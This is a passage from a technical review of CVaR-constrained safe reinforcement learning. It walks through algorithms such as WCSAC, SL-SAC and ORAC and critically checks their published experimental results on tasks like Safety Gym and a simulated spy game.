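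The policies fall short of the best possible ones. A CVaR of about 2 leaves a third of the limit unused, which Chow and colleagues attribute to local optima. The mean costs in the table are clearer evidence. The actor-critic with the probability limit has a mean cost of 1.817, against 1.326 and 1.343 with the CVaR limit. But any policy with a CVaR below 3 also meets the probability limit, so the best policy under the probability limit cannot have a higher mean cost than the best one under the CVaR limit.

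The paper gives the price paid as the larger of 5 and the current price, which would make every policy cost at least 3.07, more than any mean in the table. The formula presumably should read "the smaller of", with 5 as a cap. But then a buyer who accepts the first price pays exactly 1 every time, which beats all seven learned policies on both the mean and the tail. The experiment shows that the constraint changes the cost distribution in the intended direction, but it shows little about how good the resulting policies are.

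### Choosing advertisements

The second experiment uses an Adobe simulator trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. The agent sees 31 numbers describing a visitor and picks one of four classes of advertisement, 15 times in a row. The return is the discounted number of clicks, with γ = 0.98. The constraint requires the worst 5% of visitors to average at least 0.12 clicks, so here the cost is the negative of the return. Training used 4,096 features and N = 1,000,000. Higher is better in the tail columns below.

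| Method | Mean clicks | Standard deviation | CVaR as reported | VaR as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode-based, no limit | 0.396 | 1.898 | 0.037 | 1.000 |
| Episode-based, CVaR limit | 0.287 | 0.914 | 0.126 | 1.795 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 0.581 | 2.778 | 0 | 0 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 0.253 | 0.634 | 0.137 | 1.890 |

Chow and colleagues conclude that their algorithms keep the worst-case revenue above the target. Their figures cannot support this because the tail columns are inconsistent with the means. A VaR of 1.795 would mean that 95% of visitors produce at least 1.795 clicks, which is impossible with a mean of 0.287.

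The CVaR column has the same problem. Even a click on the last of the 15 visits counts for 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.75, so with a mean of 0.287, at most 38% of visitors can have clicked. The worst 5% are therefore all visitors who never clicked, and their average is 0, not the reported 0.126. The same calculation gives a CVaR of 0 for all four policies, which would violate the constraint. The remaining results are that the constrained policies earned 28% and 56% fewer clicks, with much less variation between visitors.

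### Evidence from Tetris

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor tested the gradient on Tetris without a constraint. They maximised the CVaR of the score over the worst 5% of games, using batches of 1,000 games. To create a choice between safe and risky play, they awarded 1, 4, 8 and 16 points for clearing one, two, three and four lines at once, and ended each game after 1,000 steps. Both the CVaR method and an ordinary policy gradient started from the same partly trained policy.

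The CVaR method ended with a lower mean score but better scores in the worst 5% of games, and a histogram of 10,000 games shows the thinner lower tail. The learned weights also make sense to a Tetris player. The largest difference between the two policies was that the CVaR policy avoided building wells, deep one-column gaps that score well when a long piece fills them but raise the stack while the player waits.

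## A learned quantile function inside the Lagrangian: Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Chow and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of new episodes for every policy update, because their gradient formula requires episodes from the current policy. An off-policy algorithm needs less new data because it stores every step the agent takes in a replay buffer and learns from each one many times, even after the policy has changed.

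Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used off-policy algorithm for continuous actions such as steering or acceleration. SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier to limit the mean cost. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which constrains the tail instead by replacing the critic's predicted mean cost with the CVaR of its predicted cost distribution. At ε = 1, WCSAC is identical to SAC-Lagrangian. The first version assumed that the remaining cost follows a Gaussian distribution. A later journal paper by Yang and colleagues added a version with an IQN critic, which learns the quantile function itself.

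### One update, in order

At each step, the agent stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state in the buffer. Each update draws a random batch of stored steps.

The algorithm first trains the cost critic with the Huber quantile loss described earlier. For each stored step, it draws a new action a′ from the current policy at the next state s′, so that the critic can learn about the current policy from old data. The target quantiles come from a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps training stable.

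The algorithm then computes the CVaR of the remaining cost, Γ(s, a), from K random fractions ũₖ between 1 − ε and 1:

Γ(s, a) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ F⁻¹(ũₖ; s, a)

This estimate is also correct for discrete costs, unlike the formal definition in both papers. Training still covers the whole range of fractions, so at ε = 0.1 only about one training fraction in ten falls in the part of the distribution that the constraint uses.

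The actor minimises

J(θ) = E[ β log π(a | s; θ) − Q(s, a) + λΓ(s, a) ]

Here Q is the reward critic, the states come from the buffer and the actions from the current policy. The first term, with adjustable weight β, rewards randomness in the policy, which keeps the agent exploring. Yang and colleagues advise requiring little randomness where safety matters, because random actions create risk.

Finally, the multiplier minimises

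J(λ) = E[ λ(d − Γ(s, a)) ]

so λ rises when the average Γ in the batch exceeds the limit, and falls otherwise. (The limit here is a discounted version of d, explained below.) Yang and colleagues usually give λ a higher learning rate than the networks, because a slow multiplier did not make the policy safe fast enough. Chow and colleagues' proof requires the opposite, with λ the slowest variable. WCSAC has no convergence proof of its own.

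### The gradient through the critic

SAC computes its policy gradient differently from the score-function method. It writes the sampled action as a smooth function of the policy's outputs and some independent noise ξ. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives,

a = tanh( μ(s; θ) + σ(s; θ) · ξ )

where μ and σ are the outputs of the policy network and tanh keeps the action within its bounds. For a fixed ξ, one can differentiate the action with respect to θ, and then differentiate the critics with respect to the action. Leaving aside the randomness term, the actor moves θ in the direction

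E[ ∇_θ a · ( ∇ₐQ(s, a) − λ∇ₐΓ(s, a) ) ],  with ∇ₐΓ(s, a) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₐF⁻¹(ũₖ; s, a)

The policy therefore shifts towards actions for which the critic predicts more reward and lower upper quantiles of cost.

Suppose an episode ends after one action a between 0 and 1, whose cost is spread evenly between 0.5a and 1.5a. The quantile function of the cost is (0.5 + u)a, the mean is a, and the worst tenth of outcomes averages 1.45a. The slope of the penalty with respect to a is λ under a limit on the mean and 1.45λ under a CVaR limit at ε = 0.1, so at the same λ the CVaR penalty pushes the action down 45% harder.

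*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) uses this estimator instead of the score-function estimator because it is less noisy. It also helps with tail constraints, because the critic provides a gradient of the tail estimate for every stored step, including steps from ordinary episodes. The sampled gradient of Tamar and colleagues uses only episodes whose returns fall in the tail.

The disadvantage of relying on the critic is that an actor trained to minimise a critic's output tends to find actions whose cost the critic underestimates. SAC guards against overestimating reward by training two reward critics and using the lower prediction, but WCSAC as published has no equivalent safeguard against underestimating cost.

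### Why the shortcut works for a mean

The gradient above treats each step separately: it changes the action at a stored state and looks only at the cost still to come from there. For a mean, the policy gradient theorem justifies this. Split the cost of an episode at step t into the part Bₜ that has already accrued and the discounted remainder:

C = Bₜ + γᵗZ(sₜ, aₜ)

The score-function gradient of the mean cost is then

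∇E[C] = Σₜ E[ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · (Bₜ + γᵗZ(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The action at step t cannot change Bₜ, and the score ∇ log π averages to zero over the possible actions. The Bₜ term therefore vanishes, leaving only the mean remaining cost, which an ordinary cost critic predicts. (In practice, most algorithms also drop the factor γᵗ.)

The same split in the exact CVaR gradient gives

∇CVaR = (1/ε) Σₜ E[ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · (Bₜ + γᵗZ(sₜ, aₜ) − VaR)⁺ ]

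Now Bₜ is inside the positive part and does not vanish. Whether a cost matters depends on the costs already accumulated in the episode, and the threshold is the VaR of the whole episode's cost. WCSAC replaces this weight with Γ(s, a), which ignores past costs and has a separate threshold for each state and action.

WCSAC's Γ and the exact CVaR weights can rank actions in opposite order. Suppose ε = 0.1, there is no discounting, and the episode-level VaR is 30. In some state, action A costs 10 for certain, while action B costs 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Γ is 10 for A and 20 for B, so WCSAC always penalises B more. But if the episode has already cost 28, A always takes the total 8 above the VaR, while B takes it 18 above with probability 0.1, or 1.8 on average. Dividing these averages by ε gives exact weights of 80 for A and 18 for B. If the episode has cost nothing so far,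 neither action can bring the total to 30, so both weights are zero.

In *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) derive the correct gradient for a learned distribution. Their formula discounts the cost distribution at each later state back to the start, adds the costs incurred on the way, and applies a single threshold, the VaR at the start state. They prove convergence to a stationary point for a critic that assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of cost values. In their small experiment in a nine-cell world, the agent learns to take a route with a guaranteed cost of 60 instead of one that costs 40 but passes a slippery cell beside a cliff.

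WCSAC took its approach from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) by Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, who were the first of these groups to train an actor through the CVaR of a Gaussian critic. Their proof of a policy gradient theorem for CVaR assumes that both the policy and the environment's transitions are deterministic. Rewards in their model depend only on the state and action, so under these assumptions nothing after the first action is random. The CVaR then equals the mean, and the theorem reduces to the ordinary one. Luo and colleagues cite counterexamples in which moving the actor towards the critic's CVaR does not lead to the best policy, a problem covered in a later section.

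### Where and how WCSAC measures the tail

Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if Γ(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every step of every episode. This can be much stricter than a limit on the whole episode's CVaR, as an example from their 2021 paper shows. An episode has two steps and a cost limit of 1.95. At each step, the agent can move, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, with no reward or cost. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 has a mean cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but exceeds the limit in 81% of episodes.

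Suppose an agent moves with the same probability at both steps, under a CVaR limit of 1.95 at ε = 0.1. If the limit applies only to the whole episode's cost, at most 9.5% of episodes may cost 2, so the probability of moving can be as high as 0.31. The per-state definition also requires the limit to hold after the agent has chosen to move at the first step. The second step may then add a cost in at most 9.5% of cases, so the probability can be no higher than 0.095. This lowers the highest permitted mean reward from 0.62 to 0.19.

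However, the algorithm does not enforce the limit at every step, because it updates the multiplier using the average of Γ over states from the replay buffer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint strictly concerns the start of the episode. They consider it valid to use replay-buffer states instead under strong discounting or in very long episodes, when every visited state can count as a start, and report that this also works well in other cases.

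That argument is reasonable for a mean but not for a CVaR. Take the 90/10 costs from the first section, in undiscounted ten-step episodes. Suppose the cost of 100 arrives at the last step, and after the first step the state shows whether it is coming. The remaining cost, averaged over episodes, is 10 at every step, so a check on replayed states gives the right answer for the mean.

The CVaR at the start is 100. By the nine later steps the outcome is certain, so Γ is 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth, or 10 on average. The average over all ten steps is (100 + 9 · 10)/10 = 19. With d = 25, λ falls, even though the worst tenth of episodes have a cost of 100, four times the limit. Longer episodes make the error worse because the start state becomes a smaller share of the buffer. With 100 steps the average is 10.9, close to the mean of 10 that the CVaR constraint was supposed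 to replace.

Discounting adds another mismatch. The critic predicts discounted costs, while the designer's limit applies to the plain total, so Yang and colleagues rescale the limit for episodes of T steps:

discounted limit = d(1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ)T)

With d = 25, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this is 2.5. The formula assumes the same cost at every step, which they admit is not strictly correct. For example, an episode with a cost of 1 at each of 25 consecutive steps has a discounted cost, measured from the start, of about 22 if those steps come first and about 0.001 if they come last.

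The multiplier can be adjusted wrongly even when costs are spread evenly over time. If each step independently has a 1.5% chance of a cost of 1, the total cost averages 15 and its CVaR at ε = 0.1 is about 22, within the limit. The discounted cost has a mean of 1.5 and a CVaR of about 3, above its limit of 2.5, so WCSAC would be too cautious. Discounting effectively shortens the period to about 100 steps, over which chance variations are larger relative to the mean.

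*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) stays closer to the original constraint. It also uses IQN, but evaluates the CVaR only at start states. This avoids the problem with replayed states, although the CVaR is still averaged over start states when they vary. Instead of using a multiplier, the method adds a term proportional to ln(d − CVaR) to the objective. This term falls without bound as the CVaR approaches the limit d.

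### The Gaussian critic and the quantile critic

The Gaussian critic predicts two numbers for each state and action, the mean Q꜀ and the variance V of the remaining cost. Both follow from the distributional Bellman equation. For the variance, take the mean square of c + γZ′, where Z′ is the future cost from the next step, and subtract the squared mean:

V = c² + 2γc E[Q꜀′] + γ² E[V′ + Q꜀′²] − Q꜀²

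The primes refer to the next state and action. The CVaR then has a closed form and needs no sampling:

Γ(s, a) = Q꜀(s, a) + √V(s, a) · φ(Φ⁻¹(ε))/ε

φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ is the standard normal quantile function. The factor after the square root is 0 at ε = 1 and 1.755 at ε = 0.1. Tang and colleagues print this factor as φ(ε)/Φ(ε), which is 0.735 at ε = 0.1 and is not 0 at ε = 1. Yang and colleagues use the correct form.

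The 90/10 costs have mean 10 and standard deviation 30. At ε = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives 10 + 1.755 · 30 ≈ 63, and the true CVaR is 100. With a limit of 75, an agent would treat this policy as safe. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, illustrate the same problem with a long-tailed distribution. But the error can go either way:

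| Tail fraction ε | CVaR from the Gaussian formula | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 52 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 72 | 100 |

At ε = 0.5 the formula is too high, because it spreads the variation over many moderately costly episodes that do not exist.

These figures assume that the critic has learned the right variance, which is hard when costs are rare. The critic's loss compares its predicted standard deviation with the square root of each variance target. When each target uses a single sampled next state, the prediction settles at the average of these square roots, which generally differs from the square root of the average target. Suppose the 90/10 outcome depends on the next state, and negative variance targets are set to zero. The targets are then 0 nine times in ten and 100² − 10² = 9,900 otherwise. The estimated standard deviation settles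 near 10 instead of 30, and the estimated CVaR near 28 instead of 63.

A quantile critic avoids both problems, since it assumes no shape and learns correctly from sampled next states. Its weaknesses are the far end of the tail, which it rarely samples, and the Huber loss. Yang and colleagues use the threshold κ = 1 and warn that the smoothing may bias the learned distribution, but they leave the size of this bias to future research. Their threshold is not small compared with the discounted limit of 2.5 in their larger tasks. When all errors are below κ, the loss is purely quadratic, and the estimate of the 0.95 quantile of a normal distribution settles 1.14 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.64.

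### The spy game

To compare the critics, Yang and colleagues invented a game in which an agency sends a spy on up to 100 missions. On each mission, the agent chooses a boldness level *a* between 0 and 1. The reward is the information gained, drawn uniformly from −0.25 + *a* to 0.75 + *a* + 0.5*a*². The cost is the traces left behind, drawn uniformly from 0.5*a* to 1.5*a*.

In the first version, every spy completes all 100 missions, so the total cost is nearly Gaussian, and the cost limit is 25. In the second, a spy has to retire if its average reward after five missions is 0.15 or less. The cost distribution therefore has two peaks, one for early retirement and one for full careers, and the limit is 15. Both critics trained for 30,000 steps, and each final policy then ran for 10,000 test episodes.

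With ε = 1, both critics brought the mean cost close to the limit in both versions. With ε = 0.1 and one peak, both kept the CVaR below 25, with the quantile critic closer to it. With two peaks, the quantile critic met the limit of 15 and the Gaussian critic exceeded it. Yang and colleagues also varied ε, with five training runs per setting. In the two-peaked game, the quantile critic met the limit at every ε, while the Gaussian critic met it only from 0.7 to 1 and exceeded it by more as ε fell. Both critics became less accurate at small ε, and the quantile critic kept the CVaR increasingly and unnecessarily far below the limit.

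The one-peaked game is a weak test of tail control. An agent with constant boldness a has a mean cost of 100a and a CVaR of about 105a at ε = 0.1. The limit on the mean allows a up to 0.25 and the limit on the tail allows a up to 0.238, so an algorithm that constrained only the mean would exceed the tail limit by only about 5%.

The Gaussian critic clearly did worse in the two-peaked game. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian formula underestimating the tail, but that explanation does not quite fit. Under the published rules, even the most timid spies (a = 0) have only a 22.5% chance of retiring early if the check happens once, so at least 77.5% of spies reach the high-cost peak. With that split, and if all the remaining spies behave similarly, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance would put the CVaR at about one and a half times the cost of a full career, well above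 the true value. As the table above shows, the formula is too low when the high-cost outcome is rare, but here most spies reach it. Either the critic had learned the wrong mean or variance, or the error arose elsewhere, for instance from averaging over replayed states.

### Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a benchmark in which a simulated robot drives to goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. Every unsafe step has a cost of 1, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The 2021 paper tested the Gaussian version on StaticEnv, a map with one fixed hazard and one fixed goal. The cost limit was 15, and the results below come from 300 test episodes over three training runs. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) is an earlier algorithm that limits the mean cost.

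| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | CVaR, ε = 0.5 | CVaR, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian is a real example of the 90/10 problem. Its mean cost meets the limit, but almost all of that cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes, whose average cost is more than nine times the limit. That average is much higher than for the worst tenth under plain SAC, which has no cost limit. WCSAC with ε = 0.1 reduced the average cost of the worst tenth to 14.3, but earned considerably less reward.

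WCSAC did not control the CVaR precisely. With ε = 0.5, the CVaR was 3.6 where 15 was allowed, which is consistent with the Gaussian formula's overestimate at ε = 0.5 in the 90/10 example. WCSAC with ε = 0.9 also earned more reward than SAC-Lagrangian despite a stricter limit, which could not happen if both had found their best policies. Chance may account for part of these results, since there were three training runs and only 30 episodes in the worst tenth.

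The journal paper compared both critics on three tasks, with ten training runs each and 100 test episodes per run. It reused StaticEnv, with a limit of 8. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to goals among several hazards and a fragile vase. In CarButton, a car-like robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards, moving obstacles and the wrong buttons. PointGoal and CarButton each had a limit of 25 and 4.5 million training steps. That equals 4,500 full-length episodes, less than a hundredth of what Chow and colleagues used for one update. The tail fraction was 0.5, far milder than 0.1, so the CVaR below is the average of the worse half of the test episodes. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a multiplier on the mean cost.

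| Method | PointGoal reward | Mean cost | CVaR | CarButton reward | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 | 21.36 | 201.06 | 247.13 |
| CPO | 21.48 | 42.99 | 50.39 | 3.62 | 80.16 | 116.31 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.81 | 24.47 | 30.11 | 0.45 | 26.18 | 35.09 |
| Gaussian, ε = 1 | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 | 11.45 | 65.03 | 80.86 |
| Quantile, ε = 1 | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
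| Gaussian, ε = 0.5 | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |
| Quantile, ε = 0.5 | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

Only the quantile critic with ε = 0.5 met the tail limit in both PointGoal and CarButton. In 2022 this was good evidence that a quantile critic could control cost where standard methods failed. However, the policy earned only about a third of the unconstrained reward in PointGoal and 3% in CarButton, where it avoided danger largely by not doing the task. On the easy StaticEnv, both critics met the tail limit at ε = 0.5, with a CVaR of 7.30 for the Gaussian critic and 7.18 for the quantile critic, but the policy trained with the Gaussian critic earned more reward (0.66 against 0.40).

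The PointGoal tail figures are suspiciously close to the means. For the Gaussian critic with ε = 0.5, a mean of 37.23 and a worse-half average of 38.29 imply that the better half averaged 36.17. If every step had the same independent chance of a cost, the worse half would average about 42. Contacts with a hazard last for several steps, which should widen the gap further. The same calculation for the quantile critic gives 24.4, barely within the limit, instead of the reported 22.60. Averaging groups of episodes before sorting them would produce such narrow spreads, but the paper describes sorting single episodes. A recent test by Tetteh and Fleming, discussed in a later section, found much heavier tails on a similar task.

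The two rows with ε = 1 show that the shape of the tail cannot fully explain the Gaussian critic's failure. At ε = 1 the variance drops out of the Gaussian formula and both algorithms limit the plain mean, yet the Gaussian version ended at 40.39 in PointGoal and the quantile version at 23.41. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and reduces overfitting, but they did not test this.

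Their record of the multiplier during training shows how the failure happened. In PointGoal and CarButton, the Gaussian version's λ soon settled at a small value while the actual costs were still far above the limit. The multiplier stopped rising because the critic's estimate had fallen below the limit, and the algorithm never compared that estimate with the costs of finished episodes. The quantile version's λ changed sharply early in training and then settled with the mean costs within the limit. The quantile version has the same weakness in principle, since its multiplier also depends on the critic alone. McCarthy and colleagues note that WCSAC can fail to reach a safe policy in complex environments. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) updates the multiplier from measured episode costs instead.

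## When the learned tail is wrong: Safe Langevin SAC and ORAC

WCSAC's multiplier depends only on the critic, so underestimating the tail can push costs even higher. Suppose the limit is 25, the true CVaR is 60 and the critic's estimate is 20. The multiplier falls, the policy takes more risks for reward, and the true CVaR rises further. The critic can learn from the high-cost episodes in the replay buffer, but the agent keeps violating its limit until the critic corrects its estimate.

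The actor's tendency to pick actions with underestimated costs makes such errors likely. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this tendency biases the estimates downwards even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose two actions both cost 10, and each estimate is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability. Each estimate averages 10, but the lower of the two averages 9 because it is 8 in three cases out of four. Bellman updates pass such shortfalls back to earlier states, where they accumulate. With γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.02 at every step grows to about 2, which is most of the discounted limit of 2.5 in the previous section.

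A reward critic with the same bias may still rank actions correctly, which is all the policy needs. The multiplier, however, depends on whether the cost estimate is above or below a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues compared the cost critic of SAC-Lagrangian with the average cost of 100 test episodes and found severe underestimation. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) used 1,000 episodes per comparison and found the same bias in CPO and in a Lagrangian method throughout training. These critics predicted mean costs. A tail critic learns from fewer relevant samples, so its errors are probably larger.

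### From quantile error to CVaR error

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, calculate how far an inaccurate quantile function can move the CVaR. For a given state and action, let e(u) be the critic's error at the fraction u, and let δ be the root-mean-square error over all fractions:

δ² = ∫ e(u)² du,  with u running from 0 to 1

The error in the CVaR is the average of e(u) over the top ε. With both integrals running from 1 − ε to 1,

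|CVaR error| = (1/ε) |∫ e(u) du| ≤ √( (1/ε) ∫ e(u)² du ) ≤ δ/√ε

The first inequality holds because the absolute value of an average never exceeds the root mean square of the same numbers. The second holds because the squared error inside the tail cannot exceed the total, δ². The CVaR error is therefore at most 1.4δ at ε = 0.5, 3.2δ at ε = 0.1 and 10δ at ε = 0.01.

The worst case is a critic that is exact outside the tail and wrong by a constant amount inside it. A critic that fails to predict a rare cost comes close to this. If it predicts 0 at every fraction for the 90/10 costs, δ = √(0.1 · 100²) ≈ 31.6. At ε = 0.1 the bound is δ/√0.1 = 100, exactly the error in the CVaR.

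A designer could allow for the error by lowering the limit from d to d − δ/√ε. Keswani and colleagues did not do this in their experiments, because δ is unknown and the critic's training loss soon became small. But a small loss is weak evidence of a small δ, because the loss measures how well the critic fits targets built from stored data and its own predictions. For example, if the buffer contains no costs, a critic that predicts zero everywhere has a loss of zero.

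### A multiplier driven by measured costs

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC) keeps the IQN cost critic and the actor's CVaR penalty from WCSAC. For the multiplier, it records the total costs of the most recent episodes and uses their CVaR:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR of recent episode costs − d))

If the critic's estimate is 20 while recent episodes have a CVaR of 60, λ now rises. The rule also avoids two mismatches described in the previous section, because the recorded costs are undiscounted totals of whole episodes. The algorithm therefore needs neither a rescaled limit nor an average over replayed states.

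The critic still determines which actions the penalty discourages. If it predicts the same tail cost for every action, the penalty has no gradient, so raising λ has no effect. The multiplier also reacts only after costly episodes have happened. When ε is small, few recorded episodes fall in the tail, so the measured CVaR is noisy.

The experiments used ε = 0.5. If the recent episodes have 90/10 costs, their CVaR at that setting is only 20. This is below a limit of 25, so λ falls and the policy meets the constraint despite the bad tenth of its episodes.

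"Langevin" refers to how SL-SAC trains its reward critics. Langevin training adds a small random push to the network weights at every step, so they keep moving among values that fit the data about equally well instead of settling on one set, as in ordinary training. SL-SAC trains three pairs of reward critics this way, takes the lower prediction in each pair and averages the three results. In Keswani and colleagues' comparisons, Langevin training gave higher rewards and less variable costs than a standard optimiser. Three pairs worked better than one, while five or ten added little.

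The ensemble does not directly improve the estimate of the cost tail. SL-SAC has a single cost critic and trains it without the added noise, because the noise made its quantile estimates unstable. The algorithm therefore does not measure how uncertain its predicted cost tail is.

### What the SL-SAC results establish

Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC on ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In six, a simulated robot moves under a speed limit, and in the other four it navigates around hazards. They set the cost limit to 25 and used five training runs per method and 30 test episodes. The main baselines were WCSAC with a quantile critic, and two off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3, each with two kinds of multiplier on the mean cost.

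Tetteh and Fleming point out that the results give the mean cost, not the CVaR. SL-SAC's mean cost was below 25 on all ten tasks and the lowest on seven, including one tie. It was below 4 on four of the speed tasks and closer to the limit on the other six tasks. The last column below gives twice SL-SAC's mean cost, which is the highest its CVaR at ε = 0.5 could be when costs cannot be negative.

| Task | SL-SAC reward | SL-SAC mean cost | WCSAC reward | WCSAC mean cost | Highest possible SL-SAC CVaR, ε = 0.5 |
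|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2dVelocity | 3,004 | 5.1 | 2,705 | 29.1 | 10.2 |
| HopperVelocity | 1,293 | 12.5 | 1,040 | 15.4 | 25.1 |
| CarCircle1 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 17.7 |
| CarGoal1 | 22.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 20.1 |
| PointCircle1 | 46.7 | 19.2 | 36.4 | 10.7 | 38.3 |
| PointGoal1 | 11.0 | 16.9 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 33.9 |

The average CVaR over the training runs must therefore have met the limit on seven of the ten tasks. We can't tell whether it did on the other three, HopperVelocity, PointCircle1 and PointGoal1. On HopperVelocity, the mean cost is 12.5 and the reported spread between runs is 23.4, so at least one run must have had a mean cost above 25.

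The new multiplier is harder to credit for these results. If WCSAC suffered from the feedback problem, its costs should be too high, but its mean cost exceeded the limit only on Walker2dVelocity. On three of the four navigation tasks, it had lower costs than SL-SAC and earned less reward, so it was too cautious if anything. SL-SAC also differs from WCSAC in its reward critics, and none of the experiments changed only the source of the multiplier. In a separate driving simulation with a limit of 0.1, all methods ended above the limit, though SL-SAC had the lowest cost.

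### When caution prevents learning

An overestimate of an action's cost can last longer than an underestimate, because the agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct the error. When the agent underestimates the cost, it tries the action, and the resulting costs correct the critic. A tail penalty adds to the problem because it depends on each action's worst predicted outcomes, which may be little more than guesses when the action is unfamiliar.

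McCarthy and colleagues showed this in the guarded maze from the first section. The long route always costs 4. The short one costs 2, or 20 if the guard is there, and the limit is 5. When the guard appears in 10% or 15% of episodes, the short route's mean cost is 3.8 or 4.7, but its CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 20, so only the long route meets the CVaR limit. WCSAC often took neither route and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think the agent failed to explore the long route because its critic overestimated that route's cost.

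Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), uses a separate policy to collect data. It trains several critics from different initial weights and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For the reward Q and for each cost quantile qᵤ, it computes an optimistic estimate:

Q⁺ = average of Q + w_R · standard deviation of Q

qᵤ⁻ = average of qᵤ − w_C · standard deviation of qᵤ

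The averages and standard deviations are taken over the critics, and the weights w_R and w_C set the degree of optimism. Averaging qᵤ⁻ over the top ε gives an optimistic CVaR, Γ⁻. The exploring policy then shifts its average action in the direction that increases

Q⁺ − λ′Γ⁻,  with λ′ = max(0, λ − (d − Γ⁻))

The weight λ′ on cost falls when Γ⁻ is below the limit, so reward counts for more there. A cap keeps the shift small, and the shift shrinks to zero during training. The policy intended for deployment still learns through WCSAC's update, so the optimism affects only which data it learns from.

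Suppose two critics estimate the CVaR of the long route at 9 and 3. Their average is 6, above the limit of 5, so an agent relying on the average avoids the route. The standard deviation is 3, so with w_C = 2, the value used in the maze, the optimistic estimate is 6 − 2 × 3 = 0 and ORAC tries the route. Both critics can then learn the true cost of 4. Optimism makes no difference when the critics agree, because the standard deviation is then 0. ORAC therefore still avoids the short route if both critics estimate its CVaR at 20, but it also avoids the long route if both wrongly estimate its CVaR at 9.

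### What optimism gained

In the maze, each method had ten training runs of 500,000 steps in each of two settings. SAC-Lagrangian never settled on the long route, as one would expect with a limit on the mean. With the guard present 15% of the time, WCSAC settled on it in six runs and ORAC in all ten. When the guard was present 10% of the time, the counts were three and eight. The overall difference, 18 of 20 runs for ORAC against 9 for WCSAC, is unlikely to be due to chance.

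The gains were smaller on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, two Safety-Gymnasium tasks that McCarthy and colleagues shortened to 400 steps, with a cost limit of 10. They trained each method ten times and tested each run on 100 episodes. For these tasks they reported both the mean cost and the CVaR.

| Method | PointGoal1 reward | Mean cost | CVaR, ε = 0.5 | CVaR, ε = 0.25 | PointButton1 reward | Mean cost | CVaR, ε = 0.5 | CVaR, ε = 0.25 |
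|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| ORAC, ε = 0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, ε = 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC and WCSAC have nearly identical results. On PointButton1, ORAC meets the limit at ε = 0.5 and WCSAC does not, but the difference of 2.3 is smaller than the reported spread of either method. At ε = 0.25, both methods exceed the limit, ORAC by more.

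The result at ε = 0.5 also depends on the weights w_R and w_C and the number of cost critics. With w_R = 4, w_C = 1 and five critics, ORAC's CVaR on PointButton1 was 9.6. Raising or lowering either weight gave values from 10.3 to 14.3, all above the limit. Ensembles of two, three and eight critics gave 9.9, 14.6 and 14.1, with no clear trend. Each of these variants had only four training runs.

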